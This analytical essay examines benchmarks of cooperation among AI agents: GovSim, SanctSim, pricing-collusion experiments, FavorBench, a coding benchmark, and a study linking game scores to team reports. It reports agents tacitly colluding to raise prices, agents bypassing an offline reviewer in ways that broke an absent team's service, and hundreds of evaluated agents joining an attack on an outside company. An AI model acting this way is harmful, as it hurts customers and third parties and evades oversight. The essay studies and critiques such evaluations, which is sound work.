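The count of two in 45 is strict. Claude 3 Opus's result on the pasture scenario counts as a collapse even though the pasture survived in four of five runs. The abstract of *Cooperate or Collapse*, as published at NeurIPS 2024, instead reports a highest survival rate "below 54%", which matches GPT-4o's average over the three scenarios.

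These models are now old, but the differences between scenarios still matter for anyone designing a test. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in every fishery run and failed in every pasture run, even though the arithmetic is the same in all three scenarios. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves one quantity, while the pasture involves both grass and sheep.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, changed the story more drastically. Their agents shared a house and had to clear away trash before it piled up, a problem they describe as mathematically equivalent to the fishery. GPT-4o-mini survived one month in the fishery but the full 12 in the house, as did Llama-2-13B, a weak model even in 2024. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns in the house, which they never did in the fishery. Curvo and colleagues think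 the models may have learned to share chores from their training text. A certification test that used only the fishery would have failed both models, even though they cooperated in the house.

### Conversation, and a hint with a number in it

Piatti and colleagues reran the four best models without the monthly discussion. Over-use rose by about 22 percentage points, and they concluded that communication is critical to cooperation.

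The survival figures give this less support. Without conversation, the resource collapsed only about a month earlier on average, a difference that could easily be chance. In the fishery, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o lasted all 12 months with or without conversation, and Qwen-110B lasted longer without it. Conversation may have mattered more in the other scenarios. In the river scenario, GPT-4o's survival time fell from 9.2 months to 2.4 without it.

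The over-use figures also have a problem, because Piatti and colleagues evidently counted something other than what their formula describes. With discussion, Claude 3 Opus has an over-use of 34.46% on the river, where each of its five runs lasted one month. Five agents making one choice each can only produce a multiple of 20% in a run, so the average over five runs has to be a multiple of 4%. Unless the silent runs were counted in the same way, part of the 22-point rise could come from the difference in counting.

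GovSim also tested a hint based on "universalization", the moral test of asking "What if everybody does that?" In the fishery, the hint was that if everyone caught more than a certain number of tons, the stock would shrink the next month. This raised average survival time by 4 months and average gain by 29 tons. Llama-3-70B's survival time rose from one month to 12 in the fishery and on the river, though it still ruined the pasture in the first month.

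The hint supplies the answer, so the agent doesn't really have to universalize. When the lake is full, the hint gives the number 10, which is the catch each agent should choose. Silverio and colleagues (2026) tested this and two other claims on recent small open models in *Reproducibility Study*, published in the journal TMLR.

- They agree that GovSim is a usable platform for studying cooperation among language models.
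- They reject the claim that only the largest models can sustain the resource. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, managed it.
- They confirm that the hint improves results, but attribute most of the improvement to the number. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently beat abstract ethical ones.

Curvo and colleagues had earlier re-run eight of the original models in the fishery, three times each, and every one passed or failed as it had before. So the original results seem to repeat fairly well, but the size of model needed to pass has changed.

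### Bad arithmetic or greed?

A collapse could come from greed or from miscalculation. Piatti and colleagues investigated the cause with four quizzes of 150 questions each. One asked for next month's stock after a given catch. Two asked for the largest sustainable catch, with and without the assumption that everyone catches the same amount. The fourth asked the model how much it would fish. Performance on each quiz predicted survival time. Piatti and colleagues conclude that most models fail because they cannot work out the long-term effects of the group's actions.

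The best predictor was the quiz that asked how much the model would fish, which accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. This result is less informative than it sounds, because the quiz question is worded almost exactly like the one that agents answer in the first month of the game.

Arithmetic ability alone doesn't explain some of the individual scores, because two models could calculate the sustainable limit but apparently didn't do so unprompted. Llama-3-70B found the largest sustainable catch in the fishery every time when told that all the fishermen would catch the same amount. When asked only how much it would fish, it chose a sustainable amount 4% of the time. In the river scenario, Claude 3 Opus calculated the limit almost perfectly, but every run still collapsed in the first month.

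Greed doesn't explain the over-fishing well either. In Curvo and colleagues' fishery, each GPT-4o-mini agent took exactly 20 tons in the first month, a fifth of the lake's stock, and together they emptied it. They scored 100% for both equality and over-use. The agents seem to have divided the stock fairly when they should have divided its growth. One of them readily agreed to cut its catch to 10 tons when talking with a stronger model, whereas an agent trying to take more than its share would presumably have argued.

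Early collapses are even harder to interpret because agents first talk to each other after the first harvest, so a group that fails in month 1 never had a chance to negotiate. Its survival time reflects a single guess about how much to harvest, made by each of five copies of the same model with nearly identical prompts.

A high score in GovSim, as in the Concordia contest, is better evidence of capability than of a cooperative disposition, because a selfish agent with some foresight would also conserve the fish.

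### One weak agent among four strong ones

Curvo and colleagues' experiments suggest that results from groups of copies don't carry over reliably to groups that mix different models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still uses a single model per team, so that differences in ability don't blur the effect being measured.

Groups made up entirely of DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4 Turbo agents keep the lake from collapsing for 12 months. When Curvo and colleagues added one GPT-4o-mini agent to four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the lake still lasted the full year in every run. When they added one to four GPT-4 Turbo agents, it lasted 3.7 months on average and never the full year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, the lake survived in only one run in three, and with three or four GPT-4o-mini agents it collapsed almost at once.

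Curvo and colleagues emphasize that strong models can persuade weak ones to fish less, and their transcripts show this. The persuasion often came too late, because the weak agents had already overfished in the first month. There were too few runs for the exact figures to mean much, but two models with the same perfect survival score can clearly differ in how well they cope with a bad partner.

Piatti and colleagues also added a hostile newcomer, prompted to make money without caring whether any fish were left. In the fishery, a group of GPT-4 Turbo agents still survived every run, and the newcomer reduced its catch after the others talked to it. However, equality fell from 98% to 86%, and average gain fell from 109 tons to 81. In the pasture and river scenarios, no group with a newcomer survived.

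All the agents in these groups still had equal rights to the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that GovSim never gives one agent the power to seize what the others have left. Real counterparties often have unequal power. For example, a large factory can threaten to leave a small supplier, which may have no such threat against the factory.

### Games in which selfishness pays

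SanctSim, a follow-up from some of the same researchers, comes closer to testing disposition. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025), seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent gets 20 tokens a round and chooses how many to contribute to a common pot. The software multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the agents who share it, whether or not they contributed. If all seven share a pot, an agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, for each token it contributes, so it gains by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

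Before contributing, each agent also chooses between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't. In the group with sanctions, an agent can spend one token to give another agent one token or take three away from it. The agents cannot talk, and they see one another's past choices only under names that change every round. If everyone contributes everything, each earns 52 tokens a round, including a separate allowance of 20 for sanctions. If nobody contributes, each earns 40.

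| Model | Type | Mean contribution (of 20) | Mean payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | traditional | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | traditional | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | traditional | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | traditional | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 |
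| o1-preview | reasoning | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | reasoning | 5.4 | 39.8 |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than every traditional model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues infer from this that better reasoning can undermine cooperation. However, the two groups of models differ in much more than reasoning. Only o3-mini can be compared with itself at different levels of reasoning effort, and its mean contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens. The results at high effort varied widely, so this is only weak evidence that more reasoning increases cooperation.

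The o3-mini agents also earned less as they contributed more. At high effort they averaged 37 tokens, less than they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Punishment is the likely cause, since each use takes a total of four tokens from the punisher and the punished agent, and these agents used it more, relative to rewards, than agents running any other model. A tester who looked only at contributions would have ranked high effort as the most cooperative setting, even though the agents earned the least there.

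Results from GovSim and SanctSim suggest that reasoning helps an agent find what benefits it. This would explain why reasoning seems to improve cooperation in GovSim, where restraint benefits agents in the long run, and reduce it in SanctSim, where free-riding benefits an agent in each round unless others punish it. In GovSim, a small model trained on reasoning succeeded where much larger models had failed. However, no one has run the same set of models through both games to check this explanation.

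*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann et al., 2025) describes MoralSim, which places the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game in stories where the most profitable move has an explicit moral cost, such as breaking a contract or violating users' privacy. No model consistently chose the ethical option, and more capable models were not generally more ethical. Choices depended heavily on which game the agents played and on whether their survival was at stake. This kind of test is more relevant to the supplier than the fishery is, because it measures whether an agent keeps a promise when breaking it would be more profitable.

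### Newer models and changed rules

Scores from newer studies are hard to compare with 2024 scores because researchers keep changing the game. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes both the conversation and the universalization hint. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) adds hunger, so each agent needs seven units a round and drops out permanently if its savings run out.

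Rehm ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times each. None of them is among the strongest models of autumn 2026. With a full-sized lake, 72.5% of the groups reached the twelfth round with at least one agent left, and 52.5% reached it without anyone starving. When agents could write their own laws as short computer programs and vote on them, the share of groups without starvation rose to 75%, but this gain is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The newer models seem to manage a full-sized lake better than most of those from 2024, but the rules have changed, so the results can't be compared directly.

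Rehm also shrank the lake until it could feed only four of the five agents. With laws and votes alone, one group in 40 got through without starvation. The figure rose to 11 in 40 (27.5%) both when the models used extended reasoning and when the group instead started with a reserve of 100 units. All 11 successful groups with extended reasoning expelled members, which Rehm's main measure doesn't count as starvation. Ten of the 11 successful groups with a reserve shared it out and kept everyone.

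## Is more cooperation between agents always better?

Some groups in Rehm's shrunken lake avoided starvation by expelling members. The remaining agents cooperated well with one another but harmed those they had expelled. Collusion is likewise cooperation that harms people outside the group or defeats rules the agents are meant to follow. A score that rewards cooperation as such will therefore also reward collusion.

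### Two sellers and a buyer

Suppose two suppliers sell brackets to the factory, and each lets an AI agent set its price. The table shows what everyone gains or loses compared with ordinary competition.

| What the suppliers' agents do | Supplier A | Supplier B | Factory | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A undercuts while B keeps its price high | 3 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Both keep their prices high | 2 | 2 | −6 | −2 |

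The suppliers face a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping the price high counts as cooperating. The factory loses 6 while the suppliers gain only 4, because the factory buys fewer brackets at the higher price and nobody profits from the brackets it no longer buys.

A tester who counts cooperative moves would give both agents 100%. A tester who averages the agents' own earnings, as the Melting Pot and Concordia contests did, would give them 2 instead of 0. Trivedi and colleagues defined social welfare as the sum of all players' points. Even that sum is 4 if the two suppliers are the only players, but it drops to −2 once the tester includes the factory. If the tester weights the factory's loss by *w*, the total is 4 − 6*w*, which is negative when *w* exceeds two thirds.

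Even when the sum includes everyone, it can be positive while one party loses. If the factory lost 3 instead of 6, the sum would be +1, and the other two companies would meet a standard based on it while enriching themselves at the factory's expense. A standard therefore has to specify whose welfare counts and whether one party's gain can make up for another's loss.

### Four sellers that never talk

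Pricing experiments with language models produce much the same pattern. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms and told them to maximize long-run profit. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, extended the experiment to four sellers and to models from four providers.

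Each of Lee's four agents sets the price of one product, which costs 1.00 to make. In each of 200 rounds, all four choose their prices at the same time, and customers respond according to a formula the agents never see. The prompt sets the goal of maximizing the firm's cumulative profit over the long run and doesn't mention undercutting or coordination. The agents can't send messages, but each sees everyone's prices for the last 20 rounds and can leave itself a short plan and a short note on what it has learned.

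If every seller sets its most profitable price given the others' current prices, the price settles at 1.33, the competitive level. A single owner of all four firms would charge 2.05, the monopoly level. Each firm earns 0.08 a round at the competitive price and 0.20 at the monopoly price, but a firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34. So the sellers face a social dilemma, like the two suppliers above. The table shows the last 50 rounds in markets where all four sellers used the same model, with 20 runs for each model. In the profit column, 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit.

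| Model | Average price | Share of the extra monopoly profit | Runs near monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 16 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 4 |

The customers are represented only by a formula, not as players, so no score based on the players' earnings would include them. Their loss can still be calculated from Lee's equations. When the price rises from the competitive level to the monopoly level, the four sellers together gain about 0.48 a round and the customers lose about 0.66.

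It is less clear whether these agents were cooperating deliberately. The GPT agents priced so high that they drove customers away and earned less than they would have by competing. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00, and in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs the price stayed there, which left each firm with less than half of its competitive profit. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. The usual theory of collusion relies on sellers punishing undercutters, but after the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude agents responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only about one time in five. Some of the high prices may therefore have come from agents opening high and tending to keep that price.

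The earlier experiment provides better evidence of strategy. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set higher prices. They also report that their main results hold with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, while Lee used each provider's cheapest model with reasoning at its lowest setting.

Counting cooperative words in the agents' notes would mislead a tester who was looking for cooperative intent. Words such as "cooperate" and "coordinate" appeared in 53% of the Gemini agents' notes and 46% of the Claude agents', but in only 24% of the DeepSeek agents'. By this measure, the DeepSeek agents look much less cooperative than the others, although they overcharged customers the least.

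Prices also depended on the mix of sellers. In markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers, prices averaged 2.08, almost exactly the monopoly price, while in markets with one seller from each provider they averaged 1.41.

### What competition law forbids

Competitors may not agree to fix prices. Daniel Glad, the acting head of criminal enforcement at the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, applied this rule to software in a speech in May 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Old Crime, New Code* (2026), his main point was that firms may not knowingly use an algorithm to achieve what they may not achieve by a simple agreement. He also rejected blaming the software as an excuse, and Fish and colleagues quote his remark that "'The model did it' is not compliance".

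Prosecutors must still prove that the competitors agreed, with the same burden of proof as in a traditional cartel case, according to Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code*. The Division takes a fairly broad view of what can count, and has argued that competitors' joint use of a common pricing algorithm can be illegal *per se*, meaning that a court need not weigh its effects, even if the firms use the algorithm differently. Mondaq's *Collusion by Code* describes this argument and a November 2025 settlement with RealPage that bars the company's pricing tool from using real-time, granular pricing data. Nobody has yet tested in court how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools*.

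Lee's sellers exchanged no messages and had no instruction to coordinate. If four real firms independently set up their agents this way, they might well have made no agreement, even though their customers would be paying close to the monopoly price. The case against them would be stronger if they had all chosen the same tool because they knew it kept prices up. A certificate that promised only lawful cooperation could therefore cover agents that harm customers as much as a cartel would.

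### Favours that bypass the reviewer

Agents can also harm outsiders while trying to be helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces FavorBench, a test in which two agents work on the same small codebase. They have separate tasks and no shared reward. Each owns certain files, which the software stops the other from editing.

In every run, one agent needs changes to files that the other owns. The rules require it to ask a reviewer, a simple script that approves only changes that harm nobody. The reviewer works for the first two tasks and is offline for the next ten. The owner can still edit its own files, so it can make the changes for the other agent without any review. The owner gains nothing by helping, since its own tasks never depend on the other agent.

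Some tasks are traps, in which the obvious change would break a service belonging to another team that takes no part in the conversation. Choudhury and colleagues checked that each trap also had a safe solution.

Owners did at least one favour in 58.8% of 400 runs across four models, and they did one in 46.9% of all tasks where the reviewer was offline. In about half of these cases, the owner acted on a request that its colleague had addressed only to the reviewer. Owners explicitly refused to help in 1.4% of tasks. On the trap tasks, 43.7% of favours damaged the absent team's service. The ranges below come from two versions of the test, one with harmless tasks and the other with traps and a reviewer who was still working.

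| Model | Tasks with a favour | Requester finished its task | Favours on trap tasks that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 67–70% | 67–70% | 25–50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42–60% | 42–60% | 52–70% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 34–43% | 35–43% | 43–75% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5.5 | 29% | 29% | 0–1.4% |

GPT agents would rank first and Claude agents last on a test of helpfulness between colleagues, but Claude agents would score far better than the others on a test of harm to the absent team. Claude agents still bypassed the reviewer in about half of their runs, so they would fail a test of whether agents follow the intended procedure.

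The damage probably says more about carelessness than about malice. The agents received no warning that another team depended on the files, and they saw only their own results after each task. When Choudhury and colleagues told GPT agents which earlier edits had broken something, the harmful share of favours on trap tasks fell from 43.9% to 20.7%, while the number of favours actually rose. Agents that had been indifferent to the other team would have had little reason to change. (The harm figures come from automated tests, but another GPT-6 model did most of the work of deciding what counted as a favour.)

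### Joining an attack

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents under evaluation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company. METR, a group that evaluates AI models independently of their developers, reports these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others, which would count as generosity in a public goods game.

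An excerpt from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that decided not to take part in its group's project and called the activity malicious. A tester who counted contributions to the project would have given this agent the lowest mark.

### Could a standard ask for the right kind of cooperation?

One could reasonably reply that nobody wants agents to cooperate unconditionally, and that a standard could require an agent to cooperate only when doing so is lawful, within its authority and harmless to outsiders.

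This works fairly well when the limit is easy to write down. In further FavorBench runs with GPT agents, owners did favours in 86% of tasks by default. With an instruction to send requests only to the reviewer, owners still did favours in 61% of tasks because they saw the requests and acted on them, and the harmful share barely changed. An instruction to edit only what their own task required stopped all favours. The owners still finished all their tasks, but the agents that needed help were stuck, even on tasks where help would have been harmless.

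Choudhury and colleagues also describe a less restrictive rule, which lets an agent give help outside its own task if a check proves that the help harms nobody except possibly the agent receiving it. They call this rule an ideal and did not test it. The check would need to cover everyone who might be affected, and it is hard to see who could list them all for an agent that trades with strangers.

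The evidence on written rules for pricing is contradictory. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested pairs of GPT-5-mini sellers in a market where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Without a rule, patient sellers charged 2.31. With a simple instruction to avoid collusion, they charged 1.04, barely more than the product cost to make. Each condition had only five runs, but the drop is very large. It is too large for the sellers' principals, because the agents gave up most of the profit they would have made at the competitive price.

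Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found in *Institutional AI* that a written ban on collusion had almost no effect. Their agents ran two firms that each chose how much of two products to make, and the usual form of collusion was for each firm to take one product. On a scale of collusion from 0 to 4, the average was 3.10 without a rule and 3.02 with the ban. It fell to 1.82 when an automated monitor could fine or suspend the firms, and the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6%. Each figure is based on 90 runs.

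GPT-5 mini took part in both studies, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The studies also used different games, wordings of the rule and measures of collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how far the firms had divided the market between them, and their monitor penalized much the same behavior. Their result shows that fines can change the behavior being monitored, but it is weaker evidence that customers would have paid less.

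A rule in an agent's instructions does not establish much about how the agent will behave. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that reasoning models tended to collude regardless of their prompts, and that their written reasoning didn't reliably reveal the collusion. It proposes that agents should pass a behavioural test in representative situations before they make decisions in real markets.

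A tester would still need to define what counts as a failure. Lee can calculate a competitive price of 1.33 because the experiment includes the customers' formula, but nobody has such a formula for metal brackets. The legal definition is too narrow if it requires an agreement. "Harmless to outsiders" is too broad, because even an honest deal between the factory and one supplier takes an order away from the other supplier. The standard would have to specify which losses an outsider can fairly complain about. For example, it could protect the factory from paying more than it would under ordinary competition, without protecting a supplier from losing to a better offer. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list this difficulty of separating harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation, known as the "boundary problem", among the open challenges in preventing collusion.

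Once someone has drawn that boundary, the test should include cases on both sides of it. FavorBench is useful here because it pairs its trap tasks with matching tasks in which no other team depends on the file. A tester could report how often an agent helps in each kind of task. An agent that always helps would score 100% on both. If the traps had no safe solution, an agent that recognized every one would ideally score 100% on the matching tasks and 0% on the traps. Averaging the two figures would hide the difference, as it does with cooperation rates. The tester would also have to record whether the agent could have discovered the harm, since an agent that ignores a visible warning poses a different risk from one that never received it.

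## Do scores in games predict behaviour in working tasks?

Even if a test draws its boundaries well, a purchasing agent's score in a fishing game is useful to the supplier only if it helps predict how the agent will handle real orders. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight language models (models that anyone can download and run) play six economic games. They then had teams of the same models work on scientific reports and checked whether the game scores predicted the quality of the reports.

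The paper's tables support a weaker claim than its conclusion that the scores robustly predict team performance. One of the six scores was consistently associated with worse reports, while the pattern for the other five depends on the outcome examined, the models sampled, or both.

### Two of the six games

Ten copies of one model play each game, in two groups of five. In Weakest-Link, every player chooses an effort *e* from 0 to 10, and player *i* earns

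2 × (the lowest effort among all ten players) − *e*ᵢ.

If everyone chooses 10, each player earns 10. If one player drops to 4, that player earns 4 and the other nine lose 2 each. The score is the model's average effort.

The O-Ring game takes its name from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each player withdraws an amount *w* between 0 and 10 from a shared pool of 200 and pays 1 point per unit. The withdrawal buys quality, and one poor worker can ruin the group's product, because a group produces

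1000 × (share of the pool left) × (*w*₁/10) × (*w*₂/10) × … × (*w*₅/10).

If both groups produce at least 50, every player receives 20 points minus the amount it withdrew. If all ten players withdraw 5, each group produces about 23, so everyone loses 5 points. If all withdraw 6, each group produces about 54 and everyone earns 14. If all withdraw 10, both groups still reach 50, but everyone earns only 10. The best common choice is therefore 6. The score is the average withdrawal.

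In both games, a player does best by matching the others once they have settled on the best choice. A player who drops below 10 in Weakest-Link, or below 6 in the O-Ring game, loses points along with everyone else. So these two games, like GovSim, mostly test capability.

The other four games come closer to testing disposition. In the commons game, players take tokens from a pool, and whatever they leave is tripled and shared equally among all ten. A player who takes a token gains 1 and gives up only 0.3, so each player gains by taking. A second version lets players spend tokens to punish members of their own group. In the public goods game, each token given to the group's pot is doubled and split five ways, so the giver gets back 0.4. (The printed prompt gives the group size as eight, which would make giving look even less rewarding than it was.) In the collective-risk game, players must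 together contribute 100 tokens over ten rounds or face a 50% chance of losing their savings.

A high score may also reflect a tendency to choose large numbers rather than cooperation. Small models such as Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-1B chose almost the maximum effort in Weakest-Link, which looks cooperative, but they also took almost the maximum from the commons. In the collective-risk game, they contributed about nine tokens a round when one would have been enough. Kumar and colleagues note that these models don't seem to distinguish between the games.

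### Four teams and one budget

For the working task, Kumar and colleagues set up four teams of two or three agents, all running the same model. One team describes a dataset, the next builds a statistical model, the third evaluates it and the last writes the report. Each team works from the earlier teams' output, and can send messages or ask for work to be redone. The datasets are synthetic, so the researchers know the right answers. In the ecology task, for example, a good report should mention a sudden shift in the populations.

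Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each report on completeness (the presence of seven standard sections), quality (the rigour of the method and presentation) and accuracy (agreement with the known facts). The study covers nearly 15,700 runs across 3,473 combinations of model and conditions, such as the task and the size of the budget.

The teams also shared a budget of between $0.50 and $10, which was meant to make restraint matter as it does in the commons game, but it probably mattered very little. At the study's prices, a run with the median number of input and output tokens cost about 15 cents, and only two of the 41 models averaged more than 50 cents. The size of the budget had no detectable effect on any of the three outcomes. The reports are therefore a poor test of whether agents hold back from a scarce resource, though they are a reasonable test of whether agents can build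 on one another's work.

### Which scores went with better reports?

The table shows how much each outcome differed, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a model whose game score was one standard deviation higher. The estimates hold constant the other game scores, the model's size, its results on standard benchmarks and the conditions of the run.

| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
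| Weakest-Link: effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| O-Ring: withdrawal | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Public goods: giving to own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Commons: taking | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Commons with punishment: taking | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Collective risk: contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |

By the study's calculations, 17 of these 18 figures are distinguishable from zero (the exception is the figure linking taking from the commons to completeness). But a buyer would struggle to use them to choose the more cooperative model. Models that made more effort in Weakest-Link wrote reports that were slightly more accurate but less complete and of lower quality. Models that gave more in the public goods game wrote reports that were better presented but less accurate and much less complete. Averaging the six games into a single "cooperativeness score"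 would combine effects that point in opposite directions.

O-Ring withdrawal is the exception, since higher withdrawals are associated with worse results on all three outcomes. Kumar and colleagues interpret a high withdrawal as greed, but in the game a player pays for its withdrawal to do its share of the work, and any withdrawal below 6 makes both groups fail. Withdrawing less is therefore more cooperative only among models that withdraw more than 6. The score may well predict something about teams, but it is hard to call that cooperativeness.

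The differences in accuracy are also very small. If the judge's five-point marks were spread evenly over the 0–1 scale, the O-Ring difference would be about a tenth of a mark. When two experts checked 50 reports, they found that the judge was off by about three quarters of a mark on average. Such errors partly cancel over thousands of runs, unless the judge systematically favours the style of certain models. A second language model agreed closely with the judge on quality (a correlation of 0.88) but much less on accuracy (0.59), which would matter most to someone relying on the report.

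### Estimates that changed sign

An earlier version of the same study covered 34 models and 1,462 conditions. After the later version added seven models and more runs, three estimates went from clearly positive to clearly negative or the other way round. If the estimates were as precise as their intervals imply, they should have moved only a little.

| Game score and outcome | 34 models (95% interval) | 41 models (95% interval) |
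|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link effort, quality | +0.091 (0.060 to 0.122) | −0.039 (−0.065 to −0.013) |
| Weakest-Link effort, completeness | +0.150 (0.079 to 0.218) | −0.096 (−0.146 to −0.045) |
| Taking despite punishment, completeness | −0.578 (−0.731 to −0.425) | +0.311 (0.199 to 0.419) |

The later version also controls for a mathematics benchmark, so the two analyses aren't identical. But the first version presented Weakest-Link effort as one of the two most consistent predictors, associated with better results on all three outcomes. A company that had screened its models on that basis would now have to reverse its criterion for two of those outcomes.

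The likely reason is that the intervals are too narrow. A model's game scores are the same in all its runs, so the 3,473 conditions contain only 41 different sets of scores. Ten of the 41 models belong to one family, Qwen3, and some of those share the same weights. Kumar and colleagues' printed equation has an error term for each observation but none for each model, and the full table in the appendix lists only one residual variance. The equation therefore treats about 85 results from one model as if they were independent evidence about cooperation.

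Suppose that some models are better at writing reports for reasons that none of the listed variables capture, and that this accounts for a share *ρ* of the unexplained variation. With *m* results per model, the true variance of an estimate is then larger than the stated variance by a factor of roughly 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. If *m* = 85 and *ρ* = 0.1, which is a guess but a plausible one, the factor is 9.4 and the intervals should be about three times as wide. At that width, the intervals for all three Weakest-Link results include zero, while those for all three O-Ring results still exclude it. Between the two versions, the O-Ring estimates barely changed on quality and completeness and kept their sign on accuracy, which is consistent with this result.

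The two commons games present the same choice, so a model that takes a lot in one probably takes a lot in the other. When two scores move together, a regression has little information for separating their effects, and it can give one a large positive coefficient and the other a large negative one. The coefficients for quality are +0.651 and −0.520, so a model that is one standard deviation greedier in both games has a predicted quality only 0.13 higher.

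Kumar and colleagues interpret the contrast as a sign that models that respond to the threat of punishment make better teammates. That is possible, but the same reasoning fails for completeness, where taking despite punishment goes with *more* complete reports. They also re-estimated everything in two stages, so that the report results couldn't influence the game scores. Every estimate kept its sign, but the two commons figures for quality shrank to +0.418 and −0.261. This check rules out one kind of leakage, but there are still too few models.

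### What does a game score add to general ability?

Suppose that all of this were fixed and the game scores did go with better reports. They could still be useless to a buyer, because strong models tend to do well at most things, and the buyer can already look up how strong a model is. The useful question is about incremental validity, meaning how much a score improves a forecast that already uses everything else we know. With *R*² as the share of variation that a forecast explains, it is

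Δ*R*² = *R*²(ability and game scores) − *R*²(ability alone).

If benchmarks alone explained 40% of the differences in quality, and benchmarks and games together explained 50%, the games would add 10 percentage points. If the figure stayed at 40%, a tester could skip the games, even if game scores correlated strongly with the reports.

Kumar and colleagues control for benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, for model size, and for whether the model reasons at length before answering. They describe their result as a predictive association and don't claim that cooperation causes better reports. With these controls, a one-standard-deviation difference in O-Ring withdrawal is associated with a difference of 0.16 in report quality, compared with 0.08 for the same difference in instruction-following. This is the study's best evidence that a game score can add predictive information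 beyond these controls.

How much the game scores add is harder to say. The full equation explains 53% of the variation in quality, 30% in accuracy and 29% in completeness, but these figures include what the benchmarks and differences in task difficulty explain. They also measure how well the equation fits the models used to build it, which is a generous standard with so few models. Adding six columns of random numbers to the five ability controls would by chance explain about 17% of the remaining differences between the averages of 41 models. A stricter test would fit the equation to 30 of the models and predict the scores of the other 11 models' reports.

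The benchmarks may also miss the abilities that working tasks require, such as using tools, keeping track of files and staying on task for a long time. An exam on general knowledge measures little of this. If the O-Ring score happens to reflect these abilities, it will appear to measure cooperation when it actually measures diligence.

One part of the study avoids this confusion by comparing each model with itself, with and without a theory-of-mind prompt, which tells an agent to consider what the others believe and intend. In the games, the prompt moved models slightly closer to the outcome that was best for the group. In the reports, it raised completeness by 0.02 but made no detectable difference to accuracy or quality. It also didn't noticeably change how often teams passed work to one another. The small effect is unsurprising because the prompt was a weak intervention, but the comparison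 that would persuade a sceptic provides almost no evidence that game scores predict behaviour in working tasks.

### Two coding agents and half the success

The cleanest way to control for ability is to have one agent do the whole job alone, as *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did for programming. Its 652 tasks are based on 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents running the same model start from the same code, and each has to add a different feature. They work on separate copies and can't see each other's changes, but they can send messages at any time. The tester then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if every test passes.

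The researchers wrote a joint solution for every set of features, which shows that the features are compatible. But the obvious ways of adding them often change the same lines of code, so the agents have to agree on who does what.

Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features. In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that fall is expected if each extra agent brings another feature that can fail. But if the agents' successes were independent, the two-agent rate would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four, so the agents also seem to have interfered with one another.

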